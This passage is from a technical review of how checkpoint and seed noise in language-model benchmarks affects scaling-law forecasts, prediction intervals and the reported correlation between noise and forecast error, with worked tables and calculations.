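The 0.95 is the least surprising result, since both quantities come from the checkpoints of training runs. The other two are better evidence that benchmarks with unsteady checkpoints also vary more between runs. But a high R² doesn't mean that the amounts of noise are equal, since R² would be exactly 1 if initialisation noise were three times checkpoint noise on every benchmark. Both quantities are also divided by the benchmark's mean score, so a low mean makes both larger, which could account for some of the agreement. The experiment supports using checkpoint noise to tell noisy benchmarks from steady ones, but gives less support for using it as the error bar on a particular score.

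*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether a short extra stage of training on artificial text improves models with 3 billion parameters. With three different seeds, the gain in average benchmark score was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. This range of 0.2 points is well below the standard deviation of 0.5 points that the paper reports across checkpoints. Three seeds are too few to show that seeds add less noise than checkpoints, and an average over many tasks may hide larger differences on single tasks.

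The number of checkpoints needed to estimate noise depends on how precise the estimate has to be. Heineman and colleagues treated the standard deviation of scores across the last 30 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model as the true value, then recalculated it on random subsets. Five checkpoints were enough for a rough estimate, which was less than twice the true value on nearly every benchmark. Getting within 20% of the true value took about 20 checkpoints. On ARC-Challenge, estimates were this close 44% of the time with five checkpoints, 70% with ten and 98% with twenty.

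The 98% somewhat overstates the reliability of 20 checkpoints, because any 20 of the 30 will resemble the full set. With 20 independent, normally distributed scores, the chance of estimating the standard deviation to within 20% would be nearer 80%. MMLU's standard deviation was much harder to estimate than that of most benchmarks, and 20 checkpoints came within 20% only 54% of the time. One outlying checkpoint among the 30 could explain this, because it would raise the standard deviation of any subset that included it.

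### Differences between benchmarks and model sizes

Some benchmarks are much noisier than others, and noise usually falls as models grow. The table shows Heineman and colleagues' results for models with 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. For each size, they measured signal using at least eight publicly available models trained with similar compute.

| Benchmark | Model size | Signal | Checkpoint noise | Signal-to-noise ratio |
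|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1.5B | 18.0% | 0.5% | 39.8 |
| HellaSwag | 32B | 2.8% | 0.3% | 8.2 |
| GSM8K | 1.5B | 58.7% | 15.3% | 3.8 |
| GSM8K | 32B | 16.0% | 2.4% | 6.6 |
| Minerva MATH 500 | 1.5B | 49.1% | 53.9% | 0.9 |
| Minerva MATH 500 | 32B | 38.3% | 8.9% | 4.3 |

At 1.5 billion parameters, the noise on Minerva MATH 500 is larger than the gap between the best and worst models, so its scores are almost useless for telling which model is better. At 32 billion, the benchmark is usable. HellaSwag's signal-to-noise ratio instead falls by almost four-fifths between those sizes because the larger models all score nearly the same, even though their scores are slightly steadier.

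Part of the difference comes from dividing by the mean score, which makes the same variation in points a larger percentage when scores are low. The 13-billion-parameter model from the forecasts scored about 6 on Minerva MATH 500, so its checkpoint noise of 14.6% is less than one point. It scored about 36 on GSM8K, where noise of only 3.7% is 1.3 points. Larger models don't always have less noise. On MMLU it was 1.0% at 1.5 billion parameters, 2.3% at 7 billion, 0.6% at 13 billion and 1.2% at 32 billion.

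HellaSwag's score is steady largely because the benchmark is long. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) compared individual questions across eight seeds of a 410-million-parameter model and found that, after adjusting for difficulty, HellaSwag questions were about three times as noisy as MMLU questions. The paper suggests that this is because HellaSwag's wrong answers were designed to fool weak models. The model then gives the right answer and its closest rival similar probabilities, so a small change in the model can reverse their order. Averaging over about 10,000 such questions cancels most of these changes. If each question fluctuated independently, the difference in length alone would give HellaSwag about a third of ARC-Challenge's noise. In Madaan and colleagues' results, HellaSwag has about a quarter of ARC-Challenge's noise.

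### Why BoolQ swings

Averaging over many questions reduces noise much less when the answers all change together. BoolQ is a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and "yes" is the correct answer more often than "no". Suppose it is correct for 62% of the questions. A model that can't answer them will score about 62% if it almost always says "yes" and about 38% if it almost always says "no". A slight shift in its preference for one word can change hundreds of answers at once, even though the model has learned nothing about the passages.

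*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, reports that models usually swing between predicting the majority answer and the minority answer on BoolQ. The models' developers found this when they measured noise over the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier 13-billion-parameter model, and they removed BoolQ from the tests they use to make development decisions. In Heineman and colleagues' results for 13-billion-parameter models, BoolQ's signal of 1.6% is barely larger than its checkpoint noise of 1.3%.

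A longer test of the same kind wouldn't remove the swings. Wang points out that noise shrinks with the number of questions in the usual way only if the randomness affects each question separately. Randomness from sampling answers does, but a change in the model's parameters can affect many questions together.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found a similar shift when they trained existing models to reason in Greek. One of their tests asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown. In one case, the share of true statements the model labelled correctly fell from 84.7% to 17.3% when only the seed changed, because the model answered "unknown" instead. Across three seeds, the overall score on their 1,000-question test varied by 7.7 points, while the sampling error they calculated for a test of that size was ±3.4. Their seeds affected a short period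 of further training, so the effect may differ in size for models trained from scratch.

### What checkpoint noise misses

Checkpoint noise doesn't measure how much the score depends on the wording or layout of the question, because a developer tests every checkpoint with the same prompt. This effect can be large. Madaan and colleagues tested MMLU in its standard format, where the model sees four lettered options and picks a letter, and in a "cloze" format, where the test program compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each answer. Their 7-billion-parameter models averaged 25.9% in the standard format and 37.5% in the cloze format. But Llama 3 70B did better in the standard format, scoring 78.7% compared with 60.6% in the cloze format.

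Using one format throughout doesn't add random scatter to the ladder scores. But if that format lowers small models' scores and raises large models' scores, it changes the shape of the curve, which can produce a systematic error.

Checkpoint noise also leaves out the variation that comes from the choice of questions, because all the checkpoints answer the same ones. For this reason, Wang objects to judging a difference between models by their training curves alone. The objection is serious if the developer wants to draw conclusions about mathematical ability in general, but it matters less for a forecast of the score on one particular test.

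The checkpoints of one run aren't independent, which is a more important limitation for forecasts. Van der Wal and colleagues found that a run's answers agreed more and more with those of its own last checkpoint as training went on, while agreement between different seeds stayed at a κ of about 0.5. Late checkpoints therefore share much of their run's random error. Suppose the last four checkpoints of one run score 40, 41, 40 and 41, and those of a second run with a different seed score 43, 42, 43 and 42. Each run has a standard deviation of only 0.6 points, but their averages are 2 points apart. Heineman and colleagues assume independence when they calculate in theory how many checkpoints are needed, so 20 neighbouring checkpoints may contain less information than their calculation implies.

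Some runs also go wrong in ways that can't be seen in the checkpoints of an ordinary run. Among the 50 runs that van der Wal and colleagues studied, two of the 410-million-parameter models had sudden spikes in their loss and ended with unusual accuracy for their size. A developer whose ladder has only one run at each size and duration could easily mistake such a result for part of the trend.

The formula can also overstate checkpoint noise, because it counts steady improvement as noise. If a model's score rose steadily by one point over its last 30 checkpoints, with no random movement, the standard deviation would still be 0.3 points. On a benchmark as steady as HellaSwag, that would be as large as the noise itself.

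## How does noise turn into forecast error?

The gap between a forecast and the target model's measured score has three parts. Systematic error is the part that doesn't come from noise. Ladder error comes from noise in the ladder models' scores, which shifts the fitted curve. The remaining part is noise in the target's own score:

forecast − measured score = systematic error + ladder error − target noise

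Suppose noise-free ladder scores would give a forecast of 70, but the actual ladder scores give 73. The target would average 68 over repeated training runs, but its only run scores 67. The systematic error is 2 points, the ladder error is 3 points and the target noise is −1 point, so the forecast is 2 + 3 − (−1) = 6 points too high. The developer sees only the 6 points and can't tell from a single forecast how much each part contributed.

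Ladder error and target noise would take different values if the developer trained all the models again. If they are independent and average out to zero, then over many repetitions

mean squared error = systematic error² + variance of ladder error + variance of target noise

Because the parts of the error add as squares, the largest one matters most. If the systematic error is 4 points and the standard deviations are 2 points for the ladder error and 1 point for the target noise, the typical (root-mean-square) error is √(16 + 4 + 1) ≈ 4.6 points. Removing all the noise would reduce it only to 4 points.

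### Ladder noise in a straight-line forecast

The ladder error is easiest to calculate when the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Suppose a developer fits the line to n ladder models by least squares, and each ladder score has independent noise with standard deviation σ. Let x₁ to xₙ be the logarithms of the models' compute, x̄ their mean and x* the logarithm of the target's compute. The forecast is then a weighted sum of the ladder scores, in which model i has the weight

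wᵢ = 1/n + (x* − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)/Sxx

where Sxx is the sum of the squared distances (xᵢ − x̄)². The variance of this sum is σ² times the sum of the squared weights. The distances from the mean add up to zero, so the cross terms cancel and leave

variance of ladder error = σ² × [1/n + (x* − x̄)²/Sxx]

The 1/n term reflects uncertainty about the height of the line in the middle of the ladder. The other term reflects uncertainty about the line's slope, which matters more the further the target is from the middle.

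For example, a ladder might have four models with log10 compute of 20, 20.5, 21 and 21.5, and a target at 23.5, which is 100 times the compute of the largest ladder model. The mean log10 compute of the ladder models is 20.75, the sum of squared deviations from that mean (Sxx) is 1.25, and the target is 2.75 above the mean.

| Ladder model (log₁₀ compute) | Distance from the mean | Weight in the forecast |
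|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.75 | −1.4 |
| 20.5 | −0.25 | −0.3 |
| 21 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| 21.5 | 0.75 | 1.9 |

If the largest ladder model scores one point too high by chance, the forecast rises by 1.9 points. If the smallest scores one point too high, the line becomes flatter and the forecast falls by 1.4 points. Lourie and colleagues derive the same pattern for power laws fitted on logarithmic scales, and conclude that errors at the two ends of the ladder distort the forecast most.

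With one point of noise in each score, the variance of the ladder error is 1/4 + 2.75²/1.25 = 6.3, so its standard deviation is about 2.5 points. The target's own noise adds 1 to the variance, so the standard deviation of the whole gap is 2.7 points. The next table shows what the developer would gain by reducing the noise.

| Change | Standard deviation of the gap (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.70 |
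| Halve the target's noise | 2.56 |
| Halve the ladder models' noise | 1.60 |
| Halve all the noise | 1.35 |

Steadier measurements of the target barely help, because most of the error comes from the ladder. This imbalance grows with distance:

| Target's compute ÷ largest ladder model's | Ladder error (standard deviation, points) | With target noise | Ladder's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
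| 1 | 0.84 | 1.30 | 41% |
| 10 | 1.64 | 1.92 | 73% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.70 | 86% |
| 1,000 | 3.39 | 3.54 | 92% |

After the first row, each tenfold increase in the target's compute adds about 0.9 points to the ladder error. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) describes the same effect for forecasts of loss, where uncertainty about the exponent affects the forecast more as the logarithmic distance from the small runs increases.

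A developer can also reduce the ladder error without making any score steadier. Spreading the four models evenly from 18.5 to 21.5 in log10 compute would cut the error's standard deviation from 2.5 to 1.6 points. The wider ladder would also cost less to train, because three of its models would be smaller and the largest would be unchanged. But it could introduce systematic error, because the smallest models might score at the floor and a straight line is less likely to fit well over a thousandfold range of compute than over a thirtyfold one.

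The calculation assumes that the noise in each score is independent. The weights add up to 1, so noise that shifts every score equally, as a hard set of questions roughly does, leaves the error unchanged. Noise adds to the error when it affects each model differently, as the luck of a particular training run does. One run at each size gives no direct measure of this luck. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) reused a published collection of 324 training runs, some of which repeated the same model size and amount of data. The losses of repeated runs usually agreed closely, with a median spread of 0.027, but in three of the 18 repeated configurations they differed by 0.17 to 0.36. Those differences are as large as the typical error of the paper's forecasts from the same collection.

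### Curves with more unknowns

The formula that forecasts task loss from model size and data has five unknown constants, compared with two for a straight line, so noise can move the forecast in more ways.

*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) gives the corresponding result for any number of constants: the variance of the fitted constants is proportional to σ²(JᵀJ)⁻¹. Here J is a table of how much each ladder model's fitted loss would change if each constant changed slightly. If two constants affect all the fitted losses in almost the same way, they are hard to estimate separately from the data. Some entries of (JᵀJ)⁻¹ are then very large, so a little noise can greatly change the fitted values of those constants.

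This happens when every ladder model has the same number of tokens per parameter. Suppose the ratio is always 20 and the exponents α and β are equal. The size and data terms then combine into

A/N^α + B/(20N)^α = (A + B/20^α)/N^α

The ladder determines only the sum in brackets, so a large A with a small B fits as well as the reverse. Choosing between these fits doesn't affect the forecast for a target with 20 tokens per parameter, but it greatly affects the forecast for one with 385, like the 13-billion-parameter target of the ladder recipe. The paper recommends adding runs at another token-to-parameter ratio when the planned runs don't determine the constants well enough.

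Even with compute as the only input, a curve that levels off is harder to extend than a straight line. Suppose task loss follows a power law that approaches a limit E. The table shows three such curves, using the four ladder models and the target from the straight-line example. The curves have different limits but the same losses at the smallest and largest ladder models. The accuracies come from the invented sigmoid in the earlier two-step forecast example.

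| E | Loss at 20 | Loss at 20.5 | Loss at 21 | Loss at 21.5 | Forecast loss at 23.5 | Forecast accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1.180 | 1.071 | 0.979 | 0.900 | 0.686 | 73% |
| 0.55 | 1.180 | 1.068 | 0.976 | 0.900 | 0.710 | 71% |
| 0.65 | 1.180 | 1.062 | 0.971 | 0.900 | 0.742 | 68% |

On the ladder, the curves never differ by more than 0.01 bits per byte. Noise of that size would make it very hard to tell which curve is right, but their forecasts differ by five points of accuracy. Zhao and Ren note that estimating the limit adds uncertainty that is tied to the uncertainty in the other constants.

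A fit to real data shows how uncertain the constants can be. *M3* (2026), which describes a model trained on financial-market data, fitted the size-and-data formula to 20 losses from five model sizes and four amounts of data. The 95% interval for α ran from 0.26 to 0.51. A tenfold increase in model size would divide the size term by 1.8 at the lower value and by 3.2 at the higher. Forecasts needn't be as uncertain as this range suggests, because errors in the constants partly offset each other. In the invented example, the curve with the highest E also falls towards it fastest.

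### From task loss to accuracy

In a two-step forecast, noise in the ladder models' task losses first causes an error in the target's forecast loss. The accuracy curve then converts this into an error in points:

error in accuracy ≈ slope of the accuracy curve × error in task loss

For the sigmoid, the slope is a × k × s(1 − s), where s = 1/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) is the fraction of the climb from chance level to the top of the curve. In the invented example, the target's forecast loss is 0.69 and s is about 0.63, so the slope is 0.75 × 5 × 0.63 × 0.37 ≈ 0.87 in absolute value. A forecast loss that is 0.02 bits per byte too low therefore makes the forecast accuracy about 1.7 points too high.

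The same error of 0.02 in loss changes accuracy by only 0.1 points at a loss of 1.60, where the smallest ladder model scored barely above chance. Errors in loss therefore matter most for benchmarks on which the target is halfway between chance and the highest possible score. Forecasts are often most useful for these benchmarks, because the target could plausibly score high or low.

The accuracy curve has its own error, because the developer fits it to noisy accuracies. If the errors in the two steps are independent, their variances add, so errors of 1.7 points from the loss and 1 point from the curve would total about 2 points. But the errors may not be independent, since both steps use the losses of the same ladder models.

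Noise in the losses also has a less obvious effect in the second step, where loss is the predictor. Least squares treats the predictor as exact. When the predictor is noisy, the fitted slope comes out too flat on average. For a straight line, if the noise is unrelated to everything else,

fitted slope ≈ true slope × V/(V + v)

where V is the variance of the true losses across the ladder and v is the variance of the noise in them. Noise spreads the points out sideways without changing their heights, so the line through them is less steep.

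This flattening is small on a wide ladder. If the true losses have a standard deviation of 0.2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 makes the slope about 1% too flat, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 makes it about 6% too flat. Suppose accuracy really rises by 0.9 points for each 0.01 fall in loss, and the target's loss is 0.4 below the ladder's average. The forecast would then be too low by about 0.4 points in the first case and 2 points in the second.

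Collecting more checkpoints makes the fitted slope less variable but doesn't remove the flattening, so the slope settles on the wrong value. Averaging neighbouring checkpoints, as the ladder recipe does, can help because it reduces the noise in each loss. The formula gives the worst case, because only fluctuations in loss with no matching change in accuracy flatten the fit. Other fluctuations reflect real changes in the model that move its accuracy along the same curve.

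### Is the target's noise a lower limit on the error?

Heineman and colleagues conjecture that a forecast's true minimum error is at least as large as the noise in the target score. They argue that any smaller error can only be luck. They expect smaller errors on benchmarks with steadier target scores, but this assumes that the scaling law has no systematic error.

Noise in the target's measured score limits how small the average forecast error can be. A perfect forecast equals the average score the target would get over many repetitions, but the measured score varies around that average. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the perfect forecast misses by √(2/π) × σ, or about 0.8σ, on average. No forecasting method can do better on average unless it predicts the noise itself.

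A single forecast can easily miss by less than σ. A perfect forecast lands within σ of the measured score 68% of the time and within σ/2 about 38% of the time. The imperfect forecast in the straight-line example, where the gap has a standard deviation of 2.7σ, still lands within σ about 29% of the time. One small error is therefore only weak evidence that a forecasting method is good.

On some benchmarks, Heineman and colleagues' forecasts for their 13-billion-parameter target model had errors well above this limit. In the table, the noise is the standard deviation over that model's last 30 checkpoints, converted to points.

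| Benchmark | Target's checkpoint noise (points) | Average miss of a perfect forecast | Actual miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.68 |
| GSM8K | 1.3 | 1.1 | 7.46 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.9 | 0.7 | 8.44 |
| Minerva MATH 500 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 17.35 |

On all four benchmarks, the forecast error was at least about seven times the limit. The true ratio is even larger, because Heineman and colleagues compared these forecasts with the target's average score over several late checkpoints, which should be steadier than the score of one. Checkpoint noise doesn't include random variation between training runs, so the true limit is somewhat higher than the table shows. But if that variation were as large as the checkpoint noise and independent of it, the limit would rise by only about 40%. Most of the error on these benchmarks must therefore come from noise in the ladder models' scores or from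 systematic error.

On HellaSwag, by contrast, the forecast missed by 0.31 points. The checkpoint noise that Heineman and colleagues measured at other model sizes suggests that a single score varies by about 0.3 or 0.4 points, so a developer who tested only the target model's final checkpoint couldn't tell whether a better forecast was possible.

Heineman and colleagues forecast scores on MBPP+ (a programming benchmark), SocialIQA (questions about social situations), MMLU and TriviaQA, with relative errors of about 2–3% on all four. The target's scores were steadier on some of these benchmarks than on others. They therefore recommend relying on the steadier ones, where the measured error is more likely to reflect the quality of the fit. This is sensible, but even when the target score is steady, noise in the ladder scores may still have pushed the curve towards the right answer or away from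 it.

### Putting an interval around a forecast

A forecast of 72% is more useful if the developer also knows whether the likely range is 70–74% or 60–84%. If the developer already knows that each score has one point of noise, a 95% interval in the straight-line example would extend 1.96 × 2.7 ≈ 5.3 points on either side of the forecast.

Estimating the noise from the same four ladder scores makes the interval much wider. Fitting the line's height and slope in effect uses up two of the scores, which leaves very little information about the scatter around the line. The multiplier therefore rises from 1.96 to 4.3. If the noise estimate were one point, the interval would extend 11.6 points on either side of the forecast. A separate measurement of the noise, such as one from repeated runs, can therefore narrow the interval without changing the forecast.

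Many researchers instead use the bootstrap. They draw a new set of ladder results at random from the original set, allowing repeats, then fit the curve again and record its forecast. After several hundred rounds, the spread of the forecasts gives an interval. Bryant and Liu warn that this interval is too narrow for predicting a new result, because it measures only how much the fitted curve varies. It leaves out the noise in the new result and any error from fitting the wrong type of curve.

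Leaving out the target's noise matters more when there are more ladder models. With four, it reduces the standard deviation only from 2.7 to 2.5 points. With 100 models, 25 at each of the four levels of compute, the ladder error would fall to 0.5 points, but the whole gap would still have a standard deviation of 1.1 points. An interval based on the fit alone would then be less than half as wide as it should be. Neither calculation includes systematic error, which training more ladder models of the same sizes doesn't reduce.

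*M3* used a related method that keeps the 20 model configurations fixed and reshuffles the gaps between the measured losses and the curve. The paper states that its intervals depend on the chosen configurations and the assumed formula, and that they don't capture variation between training runs because each configuration was trained only once.

Bryant and Liu recommend conformal prediction, which bases the interval on the errors of past forecasts. They adapt it to extrapolation as follows:

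1. Sort the training runs along the direction of the forecast, for example from least to most compute.
2. Fit the curve to the lowest 40% of the runs.
3. Forecast the loss of every run above that cut, and record each error as log(forecast ÷ measured loss).
4. Move the cut up by 5% of the runs and repeat, until it passes 85%.
5. For a 90% interval, find the range that leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of the recorded errors.

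Suppose this range runs from −0.01 to 0.03, meaning past forecasts were mostly too high. For a forecast loss of 0.69, the interval runs from 0.69 × e^(−0.03) ≈ 0.67 to 0.69 × e^(0.01) ≈ 0.70. It extends further below the forecast than above it because past forecasts tended to be too high. Unlike a bootstrap interval, it includes systematic error, as long as that error already appears within the ladder.

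The method assumes exchangeability, meaning that the error on the target is no different in kind from the recorded errors. This is hard to defend for a distant target. A recorded error may come from a run with ten times the compute of the models below the cut, while the target may have 200 times the compute of the largest ladder model. Both ladder error and systematic error usually grow with distance, so the interval is likely to be too narrow.

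The method also needs many runs. In a ladder of 16 models, the lowest 40% is only about six models, barely enough to fit five constants. Bryant and Liu applied it to forecasts of loss, using larger collections of runs. A developer could apply it to benchmark scores by recording the errors in points, but would face the same two difficulties.

### How often do the intervals contain the measured score?

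The direct way to check forecast intervals is to make many forecasts and calculate the share of intervals that contain the measured score. This share, called coverage, should be about 95% for 95% intervals.

In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) used public results from 285 models in 170 families to build intervals for benchmark scores. Their statistical model gives each family hidden skill levels, such as mathematical ability, which rise with model size and training data. A language model's skills determine its expected score on each of twelve benchmarks, and its actual scores vary around the expected ones.

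To make a 95% interval for a new model, the researchers repeatedly draw plausible values for the fitted constants and the family's skills, then draw a score at random from the resulting distribution. The middle 95% of these scores form the interval. Drawing a score adds the variation that a bootstrap of the fit leaves out.

After fitting to smaller models, Cai and colleagues tested the intervals on withheld larger models from the same families, including Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2 72B. Nearly all the intervals contained the measured score. Wide intervals can easily achieve good coverage, since an interval from 0% to 100% would always contain the score. Most intervals were narrow, but those for GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MuSR (long reasoning problems) were much wider. Scores on these two benchmarks don't rise cleanly with model size.

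Most of the intervals' width came from the spread of scores around their expected values, and little from uncertainty about the constants. This seems to contradict the straight-line example, where the ladder causes 86% of the variance. But Cai and colleagues had results from hundreds of models, which greatly reduces the uncertainty in the fit. Their spread also includes more than noise. Under their formula, a benchmark score has the variance

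μ(1 − μ)/(1 + φ)

where μ is the expected score and φ is a constant estimated for each benchmark. The formula resembles the variance due to a limited number of questions, with 1 + φ in place of that number. But φ also has to account for real differences between models that size, data and family don't explain. A wide interval for GPQA therefore doesn't show that its scores are noisy.

Cai and colleagues also tested their method on simulated data with known constants. The 95% intervals for the effects of model size and data contained the true values 91–100% of the time. Coverage was much lower for some other constants, which set the difficulty of each benchmark, and fell to 53% in the worst case. The simulated data followed the assumed statistical model exactly, so the intervals can be unreliable even when the formula is correct.

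*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* forecasts accuracy with a neural network instead of a fixed formula, and reports the forecasts' coverage, which is the share of measured values that fall within the forecast range. After seeing the first 20% of a training run, the network forecasts five quantiles of the model's later accuracy. The range from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile should contain 80% of the measured values.

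The network learns these quantiles through a lopsided penalty. For the 90% quantile, the penalty is 0.9 times the gap when the measured accuracy is above the forecast and 0.1 times the gap when it is below. The total penalty is lowest when about 90% of the measurements fall below the forecast, because the few measurements above it, weighted by 0.9, then balance the many below it, weighted by 0.1. The method needs no formula for the curve or the noise, but it needs a lot of data. The researchers trained the network on 9,504 accuracy curves, from 144 training runs tested on 66 tasks.

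The intervals should have contained 80% of the measured accuracies but contained 77.6%, or 74.6% for a version of the network that saw only past accuracies and no losses. Both sets of intervals were therefore slightly too narrow. An average over many tasks can hide larger errors, since intervals that are too narrow for a noisy benchmark such as BoolQ may be offset by intervals that are too wide for a steady one. The paper suggests adding conformal prediction to guarantee the coverage, though the guarantee would depend on new runs resembling the old ones.

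These forecasts also have an advantage over a ladder forecast, because the network is given data from part of the run whose scores it predicts. The run ends after only five times as much training as the model had when the forecast was made. A developer forecasting from a ladder has no measurements of the target, so coverage close to 80% here doesn't show that equally reliable intervals are possible for a target 100 times beyond the ladder.

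## Do noisier benchmarks have larger forecast errors in practice?

Two studies have tested this directly, and in both, noisier benchmarks had larger forecast errors. The link is less certain than the published correlations suggest, because one study covers only ten benchmarks and half of the forecast, and the other divides both noise and error by the benchmark's score, which can by itself create a strong correlation.

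### Ten benchmarks and the second step

Bhagia and colleagues, who developed the ladder recipe, found that noisier benchmarks tended to have larger errors in the second step, which converts task loss into accuracy. They measured noise in ten benchmarks by how much the task loss of their largest ladder model fluctuated over its last ten checkpoints. The correlation between noise and error was 0.82 for the target model with 7 billion parameters and 0.86 for the one with 13 billion, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means the two rise together in an exact straight line.

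The second figure adds little to the first, because both targets share the same ladder, noise measurements and fitted curves. Ten benchmarks is also a small sample. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.39 to 0.96 around a correlation of 0.82, and it assumes there are no extreme outliers. If nine benchmarks showed no relationship between noise and error, but a tenth lay seven standard deviations above their average on both, the correlation over all ten would be 0.83.

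The comparison also leaves out the first step, forecasting the loss, so it doesn't measure the error a developer would see in the complete forecast. Errors in the two steps can cancel. For example, a loss forecast that is slightly too low might raise the accuracy forecast by 1.7 points, while the accuracy curve is 1.7 points too low at that loss. The complete forecast would then be exactly right, even though the second step has an error of 1.7 points.

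### Thirty benchmarks and the target's noise

Heineman and colleagues compared noise with the relative error of the complete forecast on 30 benchmarks. They forecast the performance of a 13-billion-parameter model and measured noise across its last 30 checkpoints, spaced 1,000 training steps apart. Noise and error had a correlation of 0.653 across the benchmarks, so a linear fit on noise accounts for about 43% of the variation in error (R² = 0.426).

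Some of the 30 benchmarks are closely related, so they provide fewer than 30 independent pieces of evidence. Five are versions of the school arithmetic test GSM8K, and another six form three pairs of similar tests, one pair in competition mathematics and two in programming. If small models do poorly on arithmetic problems, the forecasts for all five GSM8K versions are likely to be less accurate.

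Heineman and colleagues measured noise in the target model, whereas Bhagia and colleagues measured it in a ladder model. The target's own noise is usually far too small to account for the forecast errors. If noise does explain the correlation, most of the effect must therefore come from noise in the ladder models, with the target's noise serving as a proxy for it. This is plausible, since a benchmark that fluctuates for a large model often fluctuates for small ones too, but Heineman and colleagues did not measure the ladder models' noise in this comparison.

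### Dividing both quantities by the score

Checkpoint noise and relative error are both divided by the benchmark's score, so a low score raises both.

Suppose two benchmarks each have one point of noise and a forecast error of four points, but the target model scores 80 on the first and 8 on the second. As a percentage of the model's score, the noise is 1.25% on the first benchmark and 12.5% on the second, and the forecast error is 5% on the first and 50% on the second. The second benchmark looks ten times noisier and ten times harder to forecast, although both have the same noise and error in points.

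The published results contain similar cases. The table converts some of them to points, using the scores implied by the two kinds of error.

| Benchmark | Target's score | Noise (relative) | Noise (points) | Error (relative) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 65 | 1.4% | 0.9 | 13% | 8.4 |
| Minerva MATH 500 | 6 | 14.6% | 0.8 | 306% | 17.4 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 65 | 2.0% | 1.3 | 6% | 4.0 |
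| HumanEval+ (programming) | 27 | 4.5% | 1.2 | 4% | 1.1 |
| GSM8K | 36 | 3.7% | 1.3 | 21% | 7.5 |
| GSM Symbolic (GSM8K with changed details) | 30 | 4.3% | 1.3 | 133% | 39.9 |

Minerva MATH 500 is about ten times as noisy as ARC-Challenge in relative terms, but slightly less noisy in points. The last four benchmarks all have about the same noise in points, yet their forecast errors range from 1 to 40 points.

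Heineman and colleagues report both noise and error for 29 of the 30 benchmarks, so the correlation can be recalculated in points. The recalculated figures here don't appear in their paper. When noise and error are both divided by the score, r is 0.77. This is somewhat higher than the published 0.653, possibly because the noise table uses different answer formats for some multiple-choice tests. When both are measured in points, r falls to 0.34, with a 95% interval from about −0.04 to 0.63.

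Dividing by the scores can produce a high correlation by itself. If every forecast had missed by the same number of points, the size of the error would be unrelated to noise. With the actual noise and scores of these 29 benchmarks, the relative figures would still have a correlation of about 0.93. A correlation of 0.65 or 0.77 between the relative figures is therefore very weak evidence that noise affects the forecasts.

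Some link may remain after the correction. The correlation of 0.34 depends heavily on a few very large errors, such as the one on GSM Symbolic. Taking logarithms of both the noise and the error in points reduces the influence of these large errors, and r rises to 0.49. Noisier benchmarks probably have somewhat larger errors in points, but the relationship is loose.

### Does a loose relationship mean that noise matters little?

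Each benchmark in the study has one ladder, one target and one fit, so its forecast error is a single random draw. Even a very noisy benchmark can have a good forecast if the random errors in its ladder scores happen to cancel.

This scatter lowers the correlation even if noise is the only cause of error. Suppose each forecast error is normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation proportional to the benchmark's noise in points. The expected correlation between noise and the size of the error across the 29 benchmarks is then about 0.54. With so few benchmarks, the measured correlation could easily be as low as 0.34 by chance.

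The size of the errors is harder to explain by noise alone. The average error was 8.3 points, while the average noise in the target's scores was 0.8 points. If noise were the only cause, the standard deviation of the forecast error would have to be about 13 times the target's noise to produce errors that large. In the earlier straight-line example, with a target at 100 times the compute of the largest ladder model, that ratio was 2.7. Noisier small models and more flexible curves could raise it, but to reach 13, the small models would have to be much noisier and the curves much more flexible.

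Hard benchmarks can also have larger forecast errors for reasons other than noise. Small models may score no better than chance on them, or accuracy may rise along a curve that the formula doesn't fit. Low scores also make the noise larger relative to the score. Noise and forecast error could therefore be correlated without one causing the other.

GSM8K and GSM Symbolic contain the same kind of problem and have almost the same noise for the target model, but the forecast error on GSM Symbolic is more than five times as large. Reducing the noise on GSM Symbolic might bring its error down to that of GSM8K, or the curve might still overshoot the score by 40 points. A developer can't tell which would happen by comparing different benchmarks. They would need to reduce the noise on one benchmark and repeat the forecast, as some experiments have done.

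### What low noise says about an observed error

Heineman and colleagues mainly conclude that when two benchmarks have similar forecast errors, the measured error is more trustworthy on the less noisy one. This is a weaker claim than saying that noise causes larger errors. In slides for a conference talk, they put the connection more strongly and described forecasts as "sensitive to noise".

The modest conclusion would hold even if noisy and steady benchmarks had equal errors on average. On TriviaQA, for example, the forecast had a relative error of 2.9%, about twelve times the target's noise of 0.2%. Chance movement in the target's score can't explain an error that large, so the forecast must have been wrong. On SocialIQA, the error was 0.8% and the noise was 1.2%. That forecast may have been excellent, or it may have been moderately bad and chance moved the score towards it.

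The paper's discussion lists SocialIQA and the programming test MBPP+ among the benchmarks with errors of about 2–3%, but its full results give errors of 0.8% for SocialIQA and 33% for MBPP+. MMLU, with an error of 3.3%, is a better match for TriviaQA. MMLU's noise was 0.6%, so its error is also too large to be explained by noise in the target's score.

Such large errors are typical. Only three of the 29 forecasts (SocialIQA, CommonsenseQA and HumanEval+) had errors within one standard deviation of the target's checkpoint noise. If every forecast had been perfect, about 20 would have.

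### Ranking training data instead of forecasting a score

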